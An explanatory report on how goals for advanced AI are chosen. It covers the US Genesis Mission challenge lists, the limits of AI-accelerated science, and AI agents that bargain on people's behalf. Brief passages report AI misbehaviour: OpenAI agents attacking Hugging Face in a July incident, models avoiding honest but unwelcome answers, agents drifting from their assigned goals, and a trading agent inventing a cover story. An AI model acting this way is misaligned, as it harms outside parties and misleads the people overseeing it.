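# How goals for advanced AI are chosen: proposed tasks, and how public and expert preferences are measured and weighed

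## What does choosing a goal for advanced AI mean?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that match or exceed skilled people on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including systems that companies are building now. A goal for advanced AI is a result that people aim for in developing or using it, such as faster scientific discovery, cheaper electricity or better government. Many of these goals compete for the same money, computing power and staff. The agenda of AI development consists of the goals that receive these resources and the share each one gets. People disagree about which goals belong on the agenda and about how to find out what the public and experts want on it.

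### Goals, capabilities, rules and a model's own aims

The phrase "the goals of AI" can cover goals, capabilities and applications. Cheap electricity, for example, is a goal. A system needs capabilities to serve it, such as forecasting demand hour by hour, proposing materials for better batteries and working out which power stations should run when. A grid operator's use of the forecasting on one country's network is an application. A goal usually draws on several capabilities, and some capabilities, such as writing software, serve almost every proposed goal.

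A developer with a goal for AI still has to decide which capabilities to pursue, and the same goal can lead to different choices. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wants AI to speed up science. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company uses FrontierScience, a test of several hundred questions that experts in physics, chemistry and biology wrote and checked. One track has problems in the style of the science Olympiads, the competitions for gifted school students, and the other has tasks closer to real research. GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the research track. Two developers could claim the same goal, but if one trained its models toward Olympiad questions and the other toward research tasks, they would probably end up with rather different systems.

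Rules for behaviour are separate from goals and cover how a model should act whatever work it is doing. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind them. Every instruction has a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because no user or business customer can switch off that safety rule, but it should generally agree to mock a user who asks for it. In another example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company, and dwelling on the need for an ethical justification counts as a violation. That rule covers how the model treats a request, but it doesn't make tobacco a goal for AI or determine what OpenAI should research over the next year.

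OpenAI draws the same line. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company argues that if its models used OpenAI's view of the social good to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a comparable document from the rival company Anthropic, describes the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have as well as their conduct. This makes the line between a company's goals and a model's own aims less clear, because values that a company instils in training might become the model's aims.

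A model may also have aims that nobody gave it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they picked. Nearly every model favoured questions whose answers resembled what models write when they are free to write anything, and all 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The more capable models preferred the short version of a task more strongly when the task was dull, such as alphabetising, than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these patterns, because training often rewards dull work.

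It is doubtful how far the preferences measured in language models count as aims. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do, although the newest models were too expensive to test. Models can also drift from a goal that people give them. In the simulations in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents worked for a time on an intermediate objective. The longer they did so, the further the goals they stated at the end had drifted from the one in their original instructions.

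Such findings matter to the study of alignment, which asks whether a system does what people intend. The choice of goals comes earlier, because even a perfectly obedient model needs somebody to tell it what to work on. There is some evidence against leaving that choice to the model. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a task from cognitive science in which learners pick their own goals. People explored gradually, and different people went different ways. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The researchers want to see this laboratory result confirmed in applied settings. Still, it is a reason to ask people which goals AI should pursue, and to treat that as a question about ends and the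 capabilities they need, leaving aside rules for behaviour and models' own aims.

### Why there is a choice at all

In autumn 2026, the strongest AI systems can do a good deal of skilled work, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the systems must succeed four times in five, the tasks they can handle are shorter, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, as Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Progress is still fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,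 found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones noted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Developers have to choose which problems to give such systems because the inputs, such as computing power and staff, are too scarce to cover every worthwhile one. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the answers show that these researchers see computing power and colleagues as things they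 can trade for something else. The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

The same OpenAI report has an example of an agenda changing. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The growth sped up after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Part of the increase came from new hires, and the rest came from researchers who shifted toward safety, which left fewer people on other work.

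Data and test facilities also impose limits. If a laboratory can make and test ten battery materials a day, a model that proposes ten thousand mostly adds to the backlog, and each battery test uses capacity that could have gone to a fertiliser catalyst. Testing may be even more of a bottleneck in government, since a city can hardly try two tax systems on the same residents in the same year.

Training targets are a less visible reason why the choice matters. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to do more of whatever scored well. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),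 which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that takes judgement, its staff considered none of the results useful. Goals with an easy automatic check can therefore advance faster than others without anyone having decided that they matter most. Proving theorems has such a check, but improving government mostly does not, because it can take years to see whether a policy worked and people will still disagree about what "worked" means. How far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks is an open question. If much of it does, the choice of training targets matters much less than it seems to.

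So far, the strongest models differ in what they are good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but only 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The differences are small, and the scores alone don't show what each company was aiming for. OpenAI has been more open about its aims for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed the model for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, and trained it to follow the templates that professionals supply.

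Choosing what to measure is partly choosing a goal. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark, or standard test, of 206 tasks from the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, which is defensible because they want to track models that are too expensive to use for many ordinary tasks. But a developer that used only GDPx to guide its work would not learn whether its model was getting better at running a benefits office, for example.

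Several groups decide these matters. Laboratories, the companies that train the models, decide what to train them for. OpenAI stressed in September 2026 that "people still set our research priorities" (Fortune, 2026). Customers influence the choice by paying for some uses and ignoring others. Governments fund research, buy systems and write the laws. Philanthropies can pay for work that companies would not. METR, for example, relies mainly on private donations and receives free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies, as The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* Members of the public take part mostly as customers, voters or donors, so anyone who wants the agenda to follow public wishes has to find out separately what those wishes are.

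### Three senses of "what people want"

Elicitation is any method of finding out what people want, from a telephone poll to a week-long citizens' assembly, and different methods pick up different kinds of preference. Suppose a woman says in a survey that she would like to cycle to work. This is her stated preference. Most mornings she drives, which suggests a different preference, called her revealed preference. Then a neighbour shows her a route that avoids the main road, she adds up what the car costs her in a year, and a colleague describes giving up cycling after one wet winter. What she wants after learning all this is her informed preference, which could be for either the bicycle or the car.

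None of the three is automatically her real preference. Her survey answer did not require her to give anything up. She may drive only because there is no safe lane, in which case her driving reveals a preference among bad options. Her informed view depends on which facts and which colleague she happened to encounter, and in a formal exercise someone has to choose those for her.

People's stated preferences differ systematically from the preferences their choices reveal, as Wang and colleagues note, citing economic research that goes back to the 1940s. Economists try to narrow the gap by making participants live with what they choose. The experiment on 20 models borrowed this idea by requiring each model to begin the task it had picked. This is hardly possible with goals for AI, because no survey can make respondents live in a world where AI developers put scientific discovery first and then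 in another where they put government first. Poll answers about AI goals are therefore stated preferences, and usually not very informed ones. Usage data records actual choices, but only among the products that companies decided to offer, so it can't show demand for a tool that nobody has built.

It can also be unclear whether a preference is about an outcome, about using AI to achieve it, or about whether the AI capability should exist at all. Someone who wants cheap energy may not want an AI system to bring it about. They might prefer new power lines and better insulation, or accept an AI system's advice as long as engineers make the decisions. Someone who would gladly let an AI system plan the grid might still not want the capability to exist, because other people could use it for other purposes. A system that can find weak points in a grid for engineers to reinforce can also find them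 for a saboteur.

This is already a practical problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and that OpenAI allows only approved security customers to use it. A list of flaws is as useful to an intruder as to the programmer who repairs them. General-purpose models, which people can use for many applications, raise the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra drafts investment memos, but it also meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's own assessment, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Whether developers could offer the memo drafting without these other capabilities is a technical question. Until they can, people who vote for one application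 are partly voting for everything else the model can do.

A careful survey about energy would need separate questions on whether respondents want lower bills, whether they want AI to do the work, and whether they want systems with the necessary capabilities to exist, given who else might use them. A person can answer yes to the first and no to the other two, but could not express this in a poll whose only question is whether AI should help bring down energy prices.

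## Which scientific problems has AI been asked to solve, and who picked them?

The United States government set out its scientific goals for AI in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. The Department of Energy leads it. The department has 17 national laboratories, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and funds energy research, and it chose problems for AI from all of these areas.

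### The lists of February and July 2026

The first list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, came out in February 2026 with 26 challenges. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, sorts them by purpose. Eight are basic science, such as training one model on particle collisions and surveys of the cosmos. Seven aim to cut costs, such as those of running the electricity grid or cleaning up nuclear waste. Six are about national security, three are about manufacturing and one is about data centres. The last is to digitise eight decades of nuclear records.

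*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) expanded the list on 22 July with contributions from more than 15 agencies. The contents page of the full document, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, lists 33 challenges in five groups: four on health, five on industry, seven on infrastructure and energy, eight on scientific discovery and nine on threats to the nation. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the same total and reports that some additions are parts of older challenges. The count is slightly uncertain because the White House announcement includes a challenge on natural resources that is missing from the contents page.

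No challenge on the February list was mainly about health. Health comes first on the July list, with challenges on chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and veterans' care. This is most likely because the Department of Health and Human Services had joined. Agencies tend to propose problems they already have the data and staff to work on, so the list depends a good deal on which agencies take part.

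The number of challenges in a group doesn't show how much money the group will get. The White House put total federal commitments at more than $5 billion but gave no budgets for individual challenges. FedScoop reported that the Department of Defense expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. If both sums count toward the total, the military supplies about 30% of it. "AI for science" describes the programme only loosely, because one of the July challenges would use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

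### From a stated problem to an AI project

Every entry on the lists has the same four parts: the problem, what AI would do about it, why the government is well placed to do the work, and how the nation would benefit.

Fusion power is an example. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A power station would have to keep a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at more than 100 million degrees inside walls that can survive next to it. The department says this requires progress in six areas that depend on one another. For example, a tougher wall material may shed atoms that cool the plasma, so a team that works only on improving the wall can make the reactor worse. The department argues that trial and error on one machine at a time can't handle such interactions.

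It proposes a shared software platform built around digital twins, computer models that follow a real machine closely enough for engineers to test changes on the model first. Detailed physics simulations are slow, so the platform would also use surrogate models, AI systems that learn from many runs of a simulation to approximate its results quickly. Engineers could compare thousands of designs with a surrogate, run the full simulation on a few of them, and test fewer still in a real device. The platform would also help control the plasma in real time.

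A surrogate model is dependable only in conditions similar to those it was trained on, and a commercial fusion plant would operate outside the range of existing machines, so experiments would still be needed to test whether the model was right. The fusion entry, which hardly changed between February and July, also sets no date or cost for judging success, although it refers to the milestones in a separate fusion roadmap.

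The entry on autonomous laboratories addresses a different problem, which is that people run most experiments themselves and there are far too many possible combinations of ingredients, temperatures and timings to try. In an autonomous laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments analyse the result on the spot, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The department expects this to produce more data for training models and to make experiments easier to repeat. The White House wants scientists to be able to run these laboratories from anywhere in the country.

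Fusion power is a goal, but several other entries on the list, such as autonomous laboratories and AI that discovers quantum algorithms, are means to something else. An autonomous laboratory could serve many goals, including some that nobody has listed. There are good reasons to fund these entries, but including them makes it harder to tell from the list what the government most wants. How much of this work the government should do itself is also debatable. IFP notes that the national laboratories pioneered autonomous laboratories for materials science, but that startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised significant capital to develop them. IFP wants the department to identify where it can still advance the field and let industry lead elsewhere.

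### Who picked the problems

The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges across fields that the White House had already made priorities, including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then had 30 days to review the proposal and work with other agencies on a longer list, which did not appear until July. Each year the secretary must update the challenges to reflect progress, "emerging national needs" and the administration's research priorities. The order has no step for consulting the public, and its provisions on outsiders are about partners who can supply AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise.

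The Department of Energy has explained its choices only in general terms. It said in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) that it selected each challenge for its potential to bring measurable benefits to Americans and to use the programme's AI systems, facilities and partnerships. It did not rank the challenges or say which candidates it had left out.

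Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, gave a more technical criterion on a visit to Brookhaven National Laboratory (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). He said a problem suits AI if it has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at it as the model grows and trains on more data. Some problems lack suitable data, and others need AI methods that don't exist yet. The criterion is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it selects for problems that AI can make progress on, which may not be the ones that matter most to people.

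Researchers could decide what to propose within the list. Department of Energy slides for applicants describe a $293 million call for proposals that covered 17 of the 26 challenges, plus four technical topics such as cybersecurity. Most of the nine missing challenges concerned nuclear weapons, nuclear security or nuclear facilities. According to the slides, the department's nuclear security agency would handle the security challenges separately. In July the department selected 278 projects.

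Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, was one of the researchers who won funding. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, reports that Isaacs learned in January that a federal grant he was trying to renew would end. He then wrote a Genesis proposal on designing synthetic genomes with AI, which his laboratory was already doing. A biologist with an equally good project that had no use for AI could not have done the same. This is only one case, but it shows how a funding list can change what scientists work on without anyone ordering them to.

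How much the programme changes the overall agenda depends on whether its money is new. Scientific American noted at the time that the executive order set no defined budget and came amid deep cuts to research grants. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). However, IFP found that most of the money for the call for proposals and for an earlier $320 million in awards came from the department's regular budget or the laboratories' own research funds. That money could have paid for other research, though the finding doesn't prove that anyone took it from a particular project.

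Congress could settle the matter by adding money. The president's budget asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing that would support Genesis, but the House subcommittee responsible for the Department of Energy left it out of its bill. In November 2026 Gil was still arguing for more funding, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies and other partners have committed more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Members of the programme's consortium are supposed to contribute resources such as computing power and expertise in return for access to the department's data and facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the organisations that have signed agreements with the department.

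### Are there too many goals?

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks it lacks focus. The executive order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, and IFP replies that the Manhattan Project had one goal, to build an atomic bomb, rather than 26. It wants the department to pick a handful of challenges and decide whether its top priority is to solve them or to build a general AI platform for scientists. IFP admits that cutting the list would be politically awkward, since some national laboratories would lose out and members of Congress would defend the labs in their own states.

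The government has instead expanded the list, from 26 challenges when IFP was writing in early July to 33 within weeks.

One argument for a long list is that nobody knows in advance which problems AI will help with, and small trials are a cheap way to find out. The first grants are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. Each team must measure whether AI gives its research a real advantage, and the department decides after about six months whether the team can compete for a grant of $6 million to $15 million. So the narrowing that IFP wants could happen later, based on results. But these tests measure whether AI improves the research, so a project could pass without lowering anyone's electricity bill.

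IFP's complaint about measurable outcomes is therefore harder to answer. Some challenges have numerical targets, such as the one on nuclear power, which aims to at least double the speed at which reactors get built and to cut operating costs by more than half. Others are vague. The challenge on nuclear waste cites an estimated clean-up bill of $540 billion, but its target is only a "significant" reduction. Even the numerical targets can be inconsistent. The full entry on the electricity grid aims for an improvement of "at least 10%" in cost and reliability, but the department's press release says "up to 10 percent", which an improvement of only 3% would satisfy.

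IFP also observes that the department drew the 26 challenges largely from projects already under way at its laboratories. The reactor challenge, for instance, builds on digital twins at Idaho National Laboratory. The Department of Energy slides also suggest this, since they show ten teams already at work on subjects such as fusion and the power grid, though some of those teams may have started with Genesis money. Building on existing work is practical if results have to come within a decade, because the data and the staff are already there. But a problem that no laboratory was working on had little chance of reaching the list, however much the public might have wanted it solved.

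Interest in AI for science predates the Trump administration. President Biden's government proposed a similar programme, called FASST, which never got past planning. Patrick McCray, a historian of science whom Riddle interviewed, compared Trump's letter to his science adviser with the letters President Roosevelt sent to his own adviser, Vannevar Bush, near the end of the Second World War. Roosevelt wrote about a war against disease and about longer lives. McCray found little of this in Trump's letter and much more about getting ahead. However, he compared only the letters, and health comes first on the July list.

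### Why some sciences move faster than others

Most research goes round a loop. In the search for a metal to line a fusion reactor, it might look like this:

1. **Hypothesis.** A researcher or an AI model proposes that a certain tungsten alloy will stay tough under years of bombardment by neutrons.
2. **Simulation or experiment.** A computer model predicts how the alloy will behave. If the prediction is promising, a laboratory makes samples and exposes them to neutrons, which can take months.
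3. **Check.** The team tests whether the samples have become brittle and whether something else, such as a faulty batch, could explain the result.
4. **Revision.** The samples were too brittle, so the team changes the recipe, or decides that the computer model was wrong, and starts again.

AI can help at every step, but it can't speed up a test that requires a year of neutron damage. The test may also be imperfect, because laboratories often use neutrons from ordinary nuclear reactors, which have less energy than those from fusion. An alloy that passes could still fail in a fusion reactor.

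In mathematics, the same loop can take minutes. A model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. If the proof is wrong, the model can try again, thousands of times if necessary, because each attempt uses little computing time. The check can also supply the score for reinforcement learning, which helps train better models.

However, checking mathematics can still take a lot of work. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what was intended. Experts have to read proofs written in ordinary prose, which can take months. No program can determine whether a correct theorem is worth knowing, so if a model produced hundreds of proofs in a week, mathematicians could need years to work out which ones mattered.

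Scientists can sometimes make an AI's predictions quick to check by doing the slow work in advance. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. AlphaFold's developers could therefore compare a prediction with a known answer almost at once, and two of them shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The National Science Foundation is now spending $100 million on datasets that it hopes will play a similar role for other sciences, FedScoop reports.

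A large dataset is not enough if the next question needs a new experiment. Researchers at Brookhaven trained a model of nuclear and particle physics on 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's heavy-ion collider, and told Gil that it showed the scaling he was looking for. The collider ended its last run the same month. The researchers can still test the model on old collisions it hasn't seen, but they will need another machine to test any prediction that requires new ones.

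### How much faster can a whole project go?

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 40 of thinking (reading, planning, calculating and writing) and 60 of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, it takes four weeks. The laboratory work still takes 60, so the project finishes in 64 weeks, about 1.56 times as fast as before.

The general rule, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is that if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here that is 1/(0.6 + 0.04). The numbers are invented, but they show where the limits are:

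| What AI speeds up | Thinking (weeks) | Laboratory (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Thinking, tenfold | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Thinking, until it takes no time | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Laboratory work, twofold | 40 | 30 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Thinking tenfold and laboratory work twofold | 4 | 30 | 34 | 2.94 |

Even infinitely fast thinking would not double the speed of this project. If AI made only the thinking ten times faster, the project would run at 1.56 times its original pace. Thinking would have to take up about 56% of the original project time for that tenfold gain to double the pace. Doubling the speed of the laboratory as well would raise the pace to almost three times the original, which is a good argument for including autonomous laboratories among the Genesis challenges.

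The rule assumes that the amount of laboratory work stays the same, but AI could reduce or increase it. If AI's predictions were good enough for the team to skip a third of its experiments, the project would take 44 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.3 times. If the team instead needed ten extra weeks to check mistaken suggestions from the AI, the project would take 74 weeks, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Productivity can also rise without any project finishing sooner, because researchers who spend less time thinking about one project can start another, as long as the laboratory has room.

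The same arithmetic applies to the plan to build nuclear reactors at least twice as fast. If design and licensing took 40% of the time and construction the other 60%, AI that sped up only design and licensing could not halve the total. The department's plan therefore also covers manufacturing and construction, where progress depends on factories, building crews and concrete.

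## Could AI help people trade, bargain and plan better?

The factories, building crews and concrete suppliers that build a reactor have no common boss, so each has to fit its plans to what the others are doing. Economists call this coordination. It works well when resources go where people value them most, and when people who would both gain from a deal find each other and make it. It often fails because the knowledge people need is scattered, because bargaining can take more time and money than a deal is worth, and because people can gain by misstating what they want. AI could plausibly help a lot with the first two problems, but it is much less clear that it could stop people from misstating what they want.

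### Why good deals don't happen

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that an economy runs largely on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty. A central office can't collect all of it and would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, even when those differences matter. Prices solve part of the problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

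But many things that people care about, such as a quiet night, have no price. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy the crops. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the rancher and the farmer would use the land in the same way whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage. The guide *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* stresses that Coase called the assumption of free bargaining unrealistic and wanted economists to study the real costs of making deals.

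Suppose a warehouse would gain 150 a week from working at night, and the noise would cost each of its 30 neighbours 4, or 120 in all. The neighbours have a legal right to quiet. Night work would create a surplus of 30, so the warehouse could pay each neighbour 4.50 and everybody would be better off. But if each negotiation costs 2, the total of 60 exceeds the surplus and the warehouse gives up. If AI agents handled each negotiation for 0.1, the total would be 3, leaving 27 to share.

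If the law allowed night work, the neighbours would have to pay the warehouse to stop. They would offer at most 120 and it would want at least 150, so the warehouse would work at night in either case, as Coase's argument predicts. But the neighbours would lose 120 without compensation, so making bargaining easier doesn't settle who should have the right in the first place.

### Agents, market rules and planners

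In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants everyone to have an AI agent that bargains for them. Krier imagines a family whose child has asthma and whose agent charges diesel trucks a fee to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option, while a woman in labour gets through free. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. For matters such as a neighbourhood's character, Krier would have agents negotiate with equal votes instead of money, which is closer to politics than to trade.

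The British government's research funding agency ARIA has taken up the idea. In a thesis for an ARIA programme, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding people to make deals with, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements.

Economists tend to be more cautious. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to be adopted first where people already hire human agents or use large platforms, such as in property and job search. They think selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Small errors in describing those preferences can add up and lead the agent to choose the wrong house. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

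Shahidi and colleagues also see a use for AI in market design, which means writing the rules for how people trade. Some good rules are impractical because people would find them too hard to follow. Few parents could rank 200 schools, for example, but an AI agent given their priorities might do it for them. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that someone should also mediate the design of the agents, so that they serve social welfare as well as their owners. An agent that bargains hard may get its owner a better price, but if everyone uses one, more negotiations may fail.

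AI could also help people who already plan. A grid operator forecasts demand, collects the costs and limits of each power station, looks for the cheapest combination that the lines can carry, and repeats the process when conditions change, such as when the wind drops. A delivery company does something similar with parcels and vans. AI could improve the forecasts and search through more combinations, and the Genesis Mission's challenge on the electricity grid rests partly on this expectation. Hayek accepted that if a planner had all the relevant information and an agreed set of preferences, the rest would be a matter of logic. A grid comes much closer to this than a whole economy, because meters record much of what the operator needs to know and nearly everyone wants reliable power at a low price.

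### Why cheap bargaining doesn't make people honest

The warehouse deal left 27 to share because the neighbours told the truth. But the warehouse's owner can't measure how much the noise bothers each neighbour, so one who loses 4 can claim to lose 6. If only one neighbour does this, the claims come to 122, the deal goes ahead and he makes an extra 2. The others can work this out too, and if all 30 claim 6, the claims come to 180 and the deal fails.

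| Neighbours who claim 6 | Cost per negotiation | Total claims | Total cost of negotiating | Left from the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 120 | 60 | −30 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 120 | 3 | 27 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 146 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 148 | 3 | −1 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 180 | 3 | −33 |

Even if negotiation were free, the deal could survive only two more neighbours exaggerating. The warehouse can also understate how much it values night work, by claiming it is worth just 125.

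Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can fully solve this problem even with one seller, one buyer and one object. Each trader knows only their own value for the object, and the ranges of possible values overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Ideally, the rules would do four things:

1. Each trader does best by being honest.
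2. Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
3. No outsider has to put in money.
4. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

No rules can do all four. The proof covers every kind of haggling, because any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both traders report their values to a coordinator, who works out how they would have played. So it also applies to AI agents, however clever they are. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives the intuition that people need a reward for being honest about what they would accept, and the gains from trade are too small to reward both sides.

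Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a used bicycle at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between. A seller who values the bicycle at 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 does best to offer about 48, so they miss a deal worth 20. In general, they trade only if the buyer values the bicycle at least 25 more than the seller does. As a result, 44% of worthwhile deals never happen, but these are the smaller ones, so the traders miss only about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better on average here. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal happen by paying a subsidy, but the smallest subsidy that works is as large as the average gains from trade.

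Negotiating is free in this example, so *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats private information as a transaction cost in its own right. An AI agent doesn't reduce that cost by saving time and legal fees.

Krier recognises the problem and suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same payout. Exaggerating mostly risks making the deal fail. This should work fairly well if everyone loses about the same. But suppose one neighbour has a newborn baby and loses 18.50, while the other 29 lose 3.50 each. The total loss is still 120, so the deal remains worth making, but paying everyone enough to satisfy the parent would cost the warehouse 555.

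Krier would also charge a percentage fee on claims made by people who keep overclaiming. A 10% fee would cost a neighbour only 0.20 for claiming an extra 2, so overclaiming would still be worthwhile if the deal was likely to go through. A very high fee would give people a reason to understate their losses instead.

An outsider could also fix the price in advance, so that nobody's claim can change it. A fixed price will sometimes prevent a trade that would benefit both sides, but McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that one buyer and one seller lose at most half the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, found that truthful trade is still impossible at fixed prices when people trade several units or several kinds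 of goods.

AI might do more good by reducing the amount of private information. The theorem assumes that the object is indivisible and that one trader's value reveals nothing about the other's. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work in which changing these assumptions changes the result. If agents could check a claim against a noise meter or the losses of similar households, exaggeration would be harder, but the neighbours would have to accept a lot of monitoring.

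### What happened when agents traded

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. The company's Claude model interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell. Each volunteer had $100 to spend, and their agents then haggled on the messaging service Slack without checking back with them. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

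Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

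Some agents failed in odd ways. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, and another invented a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a dog. The experiment is also a weak test of honesty, since colleagues trading cheap items have little reason to cheat each other.

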